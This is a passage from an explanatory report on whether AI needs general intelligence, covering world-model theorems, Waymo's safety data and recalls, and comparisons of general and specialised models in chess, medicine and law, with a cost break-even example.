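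### Do the assumptions hold outside mathematics?

Theorem 1 assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change and that the agent can see its full state. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can undo anything it does, which is not true of an agent operating a crane that can tip over.

Finiteness is a problem more in practice than in principle. The environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to learn. An environment described by just 100 true-or-false facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, and no machine could learn a separate probability for every pair of states. Real agents must either exploit patterns that many states share or do well on only some of the possible goals. The theorem is therefore better evidence that broad competence requires broad knowledge than that any existing machine has a complete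 model of its surroundings.

The theorem assumes fixed rules, so it covers only new tasks in a familiar environment. A household robot, however, moves between homes with different layouts and contents, and a town can change its road markings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes this more realistic case, in which the environment varies between episodes and the agent has to work out which environment it is in from its observations and past actions. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent that cannot learn a good model in advance will have to do some of its learning while it is working.

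The assumption of full observation excludes almost every real machine, including a crane that cannot measure the ground. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and also allows the agent to choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent could otherwise toss a coin between the two sides of every either-or goal and reveal nothing. The error limit is also looser. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, it rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 at a depth of 51, and from 0.0105 to about 0.013 at a depth of 5,001.

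Cifuentes acknowledges an odd consequence of the extension to partial observation, which is that the theorem holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Such an agent can move at random until it reaches the right state, because the goals have no time limit. It needs its knowledge only at the start, to choose the likelier side of the either-or goal, and it may achieve the goal without any sign that it has.

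The result also depends on stating goals in terms of the actual state of the environment. If the goals concern only the agent's observations, an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying environment. For example, a crane on soft ground can tip over even when its display reads below 100%. A machine trained only to keep the display below 100% would not need to learn about soft ground.

The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternatives, since 25 pushes can turn out in 2²⁵ (about 34 million) ways. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough for agents that do not choose at random. This makes it more plausible that a real agent could meet the theorem's conditions.

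### Is the world its own best model?

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing and reacting can behave intelligently without an internal representation of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues accept that later work has largely supported him, since many systems trained without an explicit world model handle a wide range of tasks. But they conclude that such training does not avoid the need to learn about the world, because any agent that is general enough will have a world model.

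The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a model. Theorem 1 shows that an observer could extract the probabilities from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the agent stores them in a recognisable form or uses them to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. Zhu notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, and that even a rule for choosing actions can contain one implicitly. Brooks could accept the theorem and still be right that engineers should not build the model by hand.

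His view applies best to machines that can look or try again without much harm or delay. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair can simply turn, without having predicted the chair. The theorem's agents have to make good choices before they have tried anything. A robot deciding whether to carry a full pan of hot oil down a flight of stairs must do the same, because it could observe the result of a bad choice only after the oil had spilled.

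## Does a car without a driver need general intelligence?

A driverless car does not need general intelligence to carry passengers around a city, as long as people decide where and when it may drive and help it when it gets stuck. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs the leading American driverless taxi service, has demonstrated this over hundreds of millions of miles. Nobody has shown that such a car could drive everywhere.

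One of the four conditions for a specialised tool is that a person handles whatever the tool does not. A car without a driver fails this condition unless someone does that job remotely. It also lacks the driver that automatic braking relies on as a fallback.

### Why rare situations are common

Most driving is routine. The difficulty comes from the many kinds of rare event, such as a mattress in the road or a loose horse. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds and each occurs once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet any particular kind about once in 800 years, but would meet some rare event about every 1,000 miles, or once a month.

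A company with a big fleet could probably manage that list. After 270 million miles, its cars would have met each kind about 27 times, often enough for engineers to notice it and prepare a response. But suppose there are a million kinds, each turning up once in a billion miles. The cars would still meet an oddity every 1,000 miles, but after 270 million miles they would have met only about 24% of the kinds. Roughly three in four of the oddities they met next would be new to the cars and the engineers.

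Nobody knows which list is closer to reality. It also matters how many unusual situations call for the same response, because a car that can safely stop for a mattress, a horse or a fallen tree does not need to tell them apart.

### Driving everywhere or driving somewhere

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote on Twitter in July 2021 that generalised self-driving was hard because it required solving a large part of real-world AI. He admitted that he had not expected this. His claim is close to, but weaker than, saying that a car needs general intelligence. Rodney Brooks, who had argued that robots could do without internal models of the world, was sceptical of early promises about driverless cars. In a 2018 essay on unusual cases, he pointed out that temporary closures and blocked streets can force people to break traffic rules to get anywhere.

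The opposing view is that a car can avoid much of the list. Engineers call a car "Level 4" if it does all the driving under certain conditions, and "Level 5" if it does so under all conditions. Waymo's cars are Level 4, and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

A Level 4 car needs an operating domain, which in California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve. A map in a Waymo document published by the state's utilities regulator, CPUC, shows the area of northern California added in November 2025. The domain can also exclude types of road. In November 2026, Waymo had 13 operating areas and had allowed its cars on freeways in only five (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

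Within the domain, the cars use detailed maps that people prepare in advance, so they do not have to work out the layout of every junction from scratch. If something goes wrong, a Level 4 car should be able to stop safely by itself, and it can also contact remote staff. On this view, the car needs only to drive well in ordinary conditions and to recognise when conditions are not ordinary, which can be hard.

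### How many miles it takes to prove safety

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a calculation of how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be confident at level C that the true rate is below F, this chance must be no more than 1 − C, which gives:

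n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

With C = 0.95 and F = 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would average three deaths and have a one in 20 chance of causing none.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in early July and had driven about 360 million by early December.

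Some crashes during those miles were fatal. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If one death counts against the fleet, the same method requires about 435 million miles, or about 578 million if two deaths count. Counting such a death in full is harsh, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately, saying it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

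Estimating the death rate precisely takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which 96 deaths would be expected.

All these figures depend on the car staying the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its safety statistics pool every version since the service began. An update can introduce a fault that could not have appeared in the previous 100 million miles, as one did in 2025.

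### Crash rates against human drivers

Injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
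| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used the same basic design for the first 56.7 million miles. Analysts give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to police. That correction is an estimate, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

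Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. IIHS went through the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. It had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. IIHS could not do the same for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. It also judged the federal reporting system too poor to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

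ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* raises the objection that the average human driver's car may be old and lack modern safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent human-driven models. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims. The comparison does not cover driving in snow or adjust for the time of day.

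Waymo's advantage over human drivers is largest where constant attention helps most. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. These include crashes where another vehicle runs into the Waymo, which it can do little to prevent.

These results are strong evidence that the cars drive well on city streets, but weaker evidence of how well they handle unfamiliar situations, because a car can respond wrongly without hitting anything.

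### What the remote staff do

Remote staff give a driverless car information or advice and usually leave the driving to its software. Waymo says its remote staff provide context in challenging or uncommon situations. Remote staff also help after a crash. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), when a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

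How often the cars need such help would be a good measure of how much they rely on people's general intelligence. Waymo discusses remote assistance on its safety page but doesn't give a rate. Kyle Vogt, then head of Waymo's former rival Cruise, said in 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote help 2–4% of the time in complex city traffic. That figure may not apply to Waymo's cars now. School Bus Fleet reported in 2026 that a Senate investigation had raised concerns about how companies use remote staff.

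California has also begun to regulate the people who support driverless cars. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

Remote help works best when cars need it at different times. If each of 1,000 cars needs help 2% of the time, 20 staff are busy on average. If 300 cars need help at once, a team of 30 can help only 30 of them at a time, and the other 270 must wait.

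On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The waiting cars added to the congestion. Engineers then gave the cars information about power cuts so that they would proceed more decisively.

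### School buses, floods and road works

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's engineers had programmed its cars to stop, and they did. The engineers had also programmed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 they changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that some cars then calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on while children could still be crossing.

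Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles, which didn't require taking them to a garage. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A staff member wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

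The safety engineer Philip Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the same question in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

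Floods exposed a different weakness, where the sensors detected the hazard but the software responded wrongly. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away.

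That day, Waymo shrank the operating domain by changing its maps and weather limits to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood while engineers worked on a permanent fix. More cars still drove into flooded areas, and a month later the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas during extreme weather, according to SFist (2026).

Road works on freeways have been the most persistent problem. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned road works in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these errors to the software, which sometimes failed to recognise the road works and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

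Waymo took its cars off freeways and changed the software to recognise road works better and slow down when uncertain. It also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff help more. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November three Waymos entered another closed construction zone. The next day a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*), and Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too. The DMV stressed that these incidents came after the corrections made in the summer (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

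The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls that Waymo announced on 20 November. The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no finished remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would assume the officer was still there. Engineers had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

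### Adding a model that can reason about odd scenes

Developers are now trying to give cars some of this missing understanding by using vision-language models. These models are trained on huge numbers of images and texts from many subjects, and can describe a scene or answer questions about it. Such a model may have learned what a burning car or a police cordon is even if no car in the fleet has encountered one.

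The difficulty is speed, because a car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m while a model spends one second on an answer. Waymo's design, described in December 2025, therefore has two parts that run together. The fast part combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors to track objects and react to them. The slower part, a vision-language model trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed the component that predicts how other road users will move and plans the car's path. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire ahead and the next lane is physically clear. The fast part finds room to pass, but the slower part indicates that passing is a bad idea.

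Using a general model for all the driving is harder. Waymo's researchers tried this in 2024 with EMMA, a model based on Gemini that turns camera images directly into a planned path. They reported that it could process only a few images at a time, did not use radar or laser sensors, and needed a lot of computing power.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has made more progress on speed. Its 2025 model Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation of the scene along with its planned path, and it responded in 99 milliseconds in road tests. On difficult cases, its plans were up to 12% more accurate than those of a similar model that produced only a path. The gain is modest, and because accuracy here means how closely a plan matches what a human driver did in a recording, we can't tell from it how many real mistakes the reasoning would prevent.

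The flood and freeway incidents all happened after Waymo described its two-part design. However much of that design the cars were using, it did not prevent the incidents.

### Which position does the record support?

For driving in selected cities, the record strongly supports the limited approach. The exact size of the reduction in injuries is open to dispute, but only an enormous bias could cancel it. The cars relied on engineers for nearly every change in their behaviour. Engineers found the fault with school buses, redrew the maps after the flood and rewrote the software for road works. Kriuk's test is based on who makes the change when conditions change, and by that test the cars are specialised tools.

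A great advantage of relying on engineers is that a single correction reaches thousands of cars within days. But because the cars are uniform, they also share mistakes. Seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day. Human drivers are less likely to misread the same cones in the same way.

The repeated failures support Musk and Brooks to some extent. Road works, floods and police officers are familiar to any adult driver, and the engineers knew about them too. But the cars could not reliably apply that knowledge to each new arrangement of cones or water, and several fixes worked only in part. One would expect this if the number of oddities is closer to a million than to 10,000. The incidents do not prove that the cars are worse than people at handling these situations, since nobody has published comparable rates for human drivers, and people also drove past the school bus in Austin.

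A driverless car probably needs broad knowledge of what happens on and beside roads, and developers' use of vision-language models suggests that they agree. The evidence does not show that it also needs the full range of human abilities. It could misinterpret a poem or a tax form and still drive perfectly.

The case for more general ability becomes stronger as a car has to drive in more places and conditions. Waymo can withdraw its taxis when a storm is coming, and its staff can remotely help a car that is stuck. A family's car on a flooded mountain road with no phone signal would have to decide without help whether the water was shallow enough to cross.

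## Do general AI models now do specialised jobs better than specialised systems?

General AI models do some specialised jobs better than the systems built for those jobs, but they still lose badly to chess engines. In medicine, two comparisons from June 2026 gave opposite results. The distinction is also blurred because many specialised systems are now language models with extra training, and many general models hand parts of a job to specialised programs.

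### Why specialists might be expected to win

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that general intelligence is the wrong goal for AI because nothing has it, including people. Evolution made humans good at what they needed for survival, such as moving around and planning, and they think their intelligence is general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better.

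They argue that a machine with a fixed supply of energy or computing can use it all on one task or spread it over many, and that each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. The shares shrink this way only if each task needs resources of its own. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorems, but those do not rule out broad competence on real problems.

Training a system on several tasks can make it worse at one of them, an effect called negative transfer. This happens when the tasks compete for the same capacity or need different values for the same adjustable numbers. Suppose a very small network has one adjustable number, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. If engineers train it on A alone, it reaches w = 1 and makes no error on A. If they train it on both, it settles at w = 0, which minimises the total error but leaves an error of 1 on each task.

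A second adjustable number solves the problem if the network can detect which task it is doing, because it can then use a different number for each. Some large language models work similarly, with a routing component that chooses which parts of the model process each input. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation inside a system that only looks general. That describes the mechanism fairly, but the owner still has one system that does both tasks.

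Training one network on two tasks can also make it more accurate at both. Suppose task A needs w = 1 and task B needs w = 1.2, and the examples for each task are so noisy that an estimate from them is typically off by 0.4. Two separate networks would each have an average squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. A shared network would settle around 1.1, which is slightly wrong for both tasks and adds 0.01 to the error, but averaging two sets of examples would halve the part due to noise, to 0.08. Its total error would be 0.09, lower than that of the separate networks. With enough examples that each estimate is typically off by only 0.05, the separate networks would have the lower error, at 0.0025 compared with about 0.011 for the shared one. Specialists should therefore do best at jobs with plenty of data of their own.

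Goldfeder and colleagues use protein folding as their main example of a specialised job. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, set a new standard of accuracy in 2021. The researchers expect that a machine that also folded laundry would predict protein shapes less accurately, unless it had a separate part for each task. AlphaFold shows how accurate a specialised system can be, but the researchers do not compare it with a general model trained on the same proteins, so the example does not show how much of AlphaFold's accuracy came from specialising.

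They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of general intelligence. A system with this ability could learn to outperform people at anything they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would judge it by how fast it acquires new skills, because speed can be measured, whereas the list of skills to test is endless. But they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, and somebody still has to choose the tasks on which to measure speed.

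A machine that could quickly learn any useful task would have a lot of general intelligence in the ordinary sense, so part of this disagreement is about words. The rest is a practical question of whether to build one system for everything or a way to produce specialised systems quickly.

### General, universal or neither

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who co-wrote the paper, had already called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are roughly Turing machines, idealised computers that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He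 also thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they played it imperfectly. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Neither argument settles much. A cheap laptop is also roughly a Turing machine, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. The other argument is weak because nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn, so failing at them is hardly a limitation. A machine's usefulness depends on how well it handles the problems that come up, and both sides agree that people learn an impressive range of those.

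In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) went much further than Hassabis and concluded that current AI is generally intelligent. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they require breadth, meaning ability in many fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each field. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either. They sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and few people reach the third.

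Philosophers raised several objections in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin said that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence, so it matters how a system produces its answers. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but later dismiss the need for a body as a bias towards humans.

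Chen and colleagues differ most sharply from Goldfeder and colleagues on learning. They argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain standard is just as good as one who needed one year, so the huge amount of data that language models need does not count against them. If speed of learning is the measure of intelligence, that need for data counts heavily against the models. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said that he would probably have called today's models generally intelligent if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still cannot learn from experience. Hassabis defends the idea of general intelligence, but Fortune (2026) quoted him in January as saying that current systems were "nowhere near" the human level.

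None of this settles which system a hospital or a law firm should buy. The buyer has to compare the systems on the particular job. Chen and colleagues themselves mention that a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but has no general intelligence.

### Chess

Specialised chess programs still play chess far better than general models. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3652 for Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, and 3444 for its rival Leela, as of April 2026. Stockfish is free and runs on an ordinary laptop.

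Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested general models against a small chess model of their own called QUEEN, which has about 4 billion adjustable numbers. That is roughly a thousandth of the size of the largest general models, by their account. Each model played 32 games against eight engines of varying strength. Their ratings use the scale of the website Lichess, so they are not directly comparable with the two engine ratings above:

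| Player | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |
| C1-4B, an earlier chess-trained language model | 514 |

On such scales, a lead of 400 rating points means the stronger player should score about 10 of every 11 game points. QUEEN leads Gemini by nearly 500 rating points. Each model played only 32 games, so the exact ratings are uncertain, but a lead that large is very unlikely to be due to luck.

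Specialising did not guarantee success, however. C1-4B is about as small as QUEEN and was also specially trained in chess, but it lost every game.

General models have improved quickly at chess. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 was the only language model it rated that could beat the average Chess.com user, who is not a strong player. Less than a year later, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol would beat most club players. Nobody trained them mainly for chess, so their skill is good evidence of broad ability, but chess engines are still better at finding the best move.

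The general models explained chess better than QUEEN did. On a scale of 1 to 5 for using chess ideas correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, Gemini 3.30 and QUEEN 2.76. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge and may have favoured its own explanations, but it scored Gemini above QUEEN too.

### Medicine and law

OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature, answers doctors' questions and gives references. It is much less specialised than a chess engine, since doctors can ask it about almost anything in medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 real questions from doctors. For each comparison, one of 149 doctors, chosen to match the question's specialty, saw two answers without knowing which system had written them and either picked the better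 one or rated them about equal.

The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude −2, Gemini −2 and GPT-5.5 −21. Doctors comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 15% of the time, and rated the two equal in the rest. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, so length may explain part of its low score.

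A study from NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, had just reached the opposite conclusion. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes how Eric Oermann and colleagues tested the medical products OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against slightly older general models. The general models did better on 500 questions from two standard tests, where other AI models graded the answers, and on 100 real clinical questions, where 12 doctors graded them.

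Both studies share a serious weakness. Feng and colleagues took their real questions from OpenEvidence's users, while the NYU questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, so each kind of system won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. Doctors may well use the two kinds for different purposes. Adam Rodman, a doctor not involved in either study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model.

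This can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used questions from HealthBench, a public test, and still disagreed. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead on those questions was smaller, at 14 points. Grading by AI doesn't obviously explain the difference either, because the AI judges that Feng and colleagues tried mostly picked the same winner as the doctors.

Commercial interests make both results harder to trust. OpenEvidence collected the data for Feng and colleagues' study and sent out the survey, and only about 1% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed finished the evaluation. The company accused the NYU team of wanting to build a competing product, but Oermann says the team disclosed its interests properly. Neither kind of system seems to have a clear lead across medicine as a whole. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, also told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim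 that any of these systems improves patients' health.

Other tests help to separate the effects of medical training and model size. *Medmarks* (2026) found that models with extra medical training generally beat the general models they were built from. But in *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested 38 models, the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and clearly beat the best medical model. Medical training therefore seems to help a model of a given size, but a much larger general model can still do better.

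The picture looks similar in law, but the evidence is thinner. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research tools with ChatGPT and human lawyers. The test had 200 questions about US law, and the companies that dominate the market did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. LawSites (2025) reported that the legal tools and ChatGPT were more accurate than the lawyers. One of the tools, Alexi, scored 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to a press release from Alexi's maker on Business Wire. Alexi was also 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law, such as statutes and court decisions.

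These specialised systems may help most by providing better sources. OpenEvidence's biggest lead in Feng and colleagues' study, 39 points, was for the quality of its sources. That could matter a great deal to a doctor or lawyer who has to check an answer before acting on it.

### Small models with special training

A hospital that wants software to read thousands of similar images may not need a large model at all. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, gave Google's small Gemma 3 models extra training on medical text and images to make MedGemma, which comes in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion adjustable numbers. They compared these with larger general models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Higher scores are better:

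| Test | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 64.1 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Harder expert questions | 14.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Skin photographs | 71.8 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Tissue samples | 69.8 | 71.6 | 42.7 |
| Retina photographs | 64.9 | 75.3 | 27.7 |
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 50.1 | 45.3 | 39.2 |

The large model did better on questions that need wide knowledge, and the small ones did better on most of the images. The 4B version needed 1/500 as much computing as the model in the comparison that needed the most. For a hospital with many routine images, that could be reason enough to choose the 4B version even if the accuracy were equal.

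The lead on tissue and retina photographs is probably somewhat inflated, because MedGemma had trained on other images from the same collections. The lead was much smaller on the X-ray collection in the last row, which MedGemma's developers had not used. Google's researchers also acknowledge that some programs made only for tissue samples do better on several tests than MedGemma, a broader specialist.

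The 4B model did badly when it acted as a doctor in a simulated consultation, asking questions and interpreting the results, because it had difficulty following the instructions. The 27B version did better than human doctors on one set of these consultations. A very small model may therefore be good enough for one step of a job but not for running all of it.

Specialised training made MedGemma only slightly worse at general tests, so negative transfer seems to have been mild. Starting from a general model also saved the developers from having to teach it language from scratch, a benefit that comparisons between specialists and generalists can hide. Similarly, the controller that ran seven humanoid robots did worse than specialised controllers until, with further training on a particular robot, it did better than them. LocoFormer nearly matched its specialised counterparts without such training,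 but needed far more computing.

### General models that use specialised programs

Many AI systems no longer choose between the two designs. As Nilsson predicted in 1995, general models now use specialised programs as tools, usually in these steps:

1. The model reads a request and decides whether one of its available programs would help.
2. It puts the relevant facts into the form that the program requires.
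3. The harness runs the program and returns the result to the model.
4. The model uses the result in its answer, or tries something else.

For example, a doctor might ask whether a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg can have the usual dose of a drug. The model could choose a standard formula that uses a blood test to estimate how well his kidneys clear waste. If the test result is 1.4, the formula gives (140 − 70) × 72 / (72 × 1.4) = 50 millilitres a minute, which is low enough for some drugs to need a smaller dose. A calculator program will do the arithmetic correctly, but if the model takes the weight from a record in pounds and enters 159, it will return 110, which suggests healthy kidneys. The crane operator who enters the wrong number of ropes causes the same kind of failure.

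Engineers can also join the two more closely. QUEEN combines a general language model with a version of Leela's neural network, which has only 240 million adjustable numbers. Bhaskar and colleagues trained connections between them so that the language model could use the chess network's analysis of a position. They trained it first on simple questions, such as which pieces stood on a certain line, then on harder ones about positions several moves ahead, and then on examples of good explanations from GPT-5.6 Sol.

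After that, the model improved through seven rounds of practice. In each round it picked three promising moves, explained the position that followed each, and trained on a combined explanation of which move was best. Stockfish checked the moves so the model did not learn from bad advice. The model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

The specialised part of this system was essential, because general knowledge contributed fluent language but very little chess skill. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the chess network with a written description of the board, the early version's score fell from 1782 to 514. When they replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations with ones generated from Stockfish's old hand-written rules, the model was stronger after the same number of rounds, scoring 2497 against 2346.

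Even so, QUEEN plays worse than the chess network inside it, because some of what the network has learned is hard to put into words. A general model that took its moves from Stockfish would play far better than QUEEN, but it would have to work out the reasons for each move afterwards.

Whether a model that uses Stockfish is good at chess depends on whether Stockfish counts as part of the system. The same question arises with a harness that stores a model's notes. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants good moves, but anyone who wants to predict how the system will do at a different game should test it without Stockfish.

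When no suitable program exists, a general model that can write software can write one. People did the same for chess, writing programs that play very well even though, in LeCun's view, humans play badly. Using a program has some advantages over asking the model every time, because the program gives the same output for the same input, engineers can test it before anyone relies on it, and it can keep running without the model. If the job changes and the model rewrites the program without help, the combined system has adapted in Kriuk's sense, although the program on its own is still narrow.

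Goldfeder and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they recommend combining strong specialists into larger systems. They want engineers to design how these specialists work together. Letting a general model decide which specialist to use instead is more flexible, but the model could choose the wrong one.

### When a specialised tool is cheaper

If two systems do a job equally well, the choice depends mostly on how often somebody will use them. Suppose a specialised tool costs $200,000 to build and $0.001 per use, while a general model costs $2,000 to set up and $0.05 per use. After n uses, the costs are equal when:

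200,000 + 0.001n = 2,000 + 0.05n

n = 198,000 / 0.049 ≈ 4.04 million

Below about 4 million uses the general model is cheaper, and above that the tool is. The figure is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Uses before the tool is cheaper |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.04 million |
| The general model's price per use halves | 8.25 million |
| A general model helps to write the tool, which then costs $20,000 to build | 367,000 |
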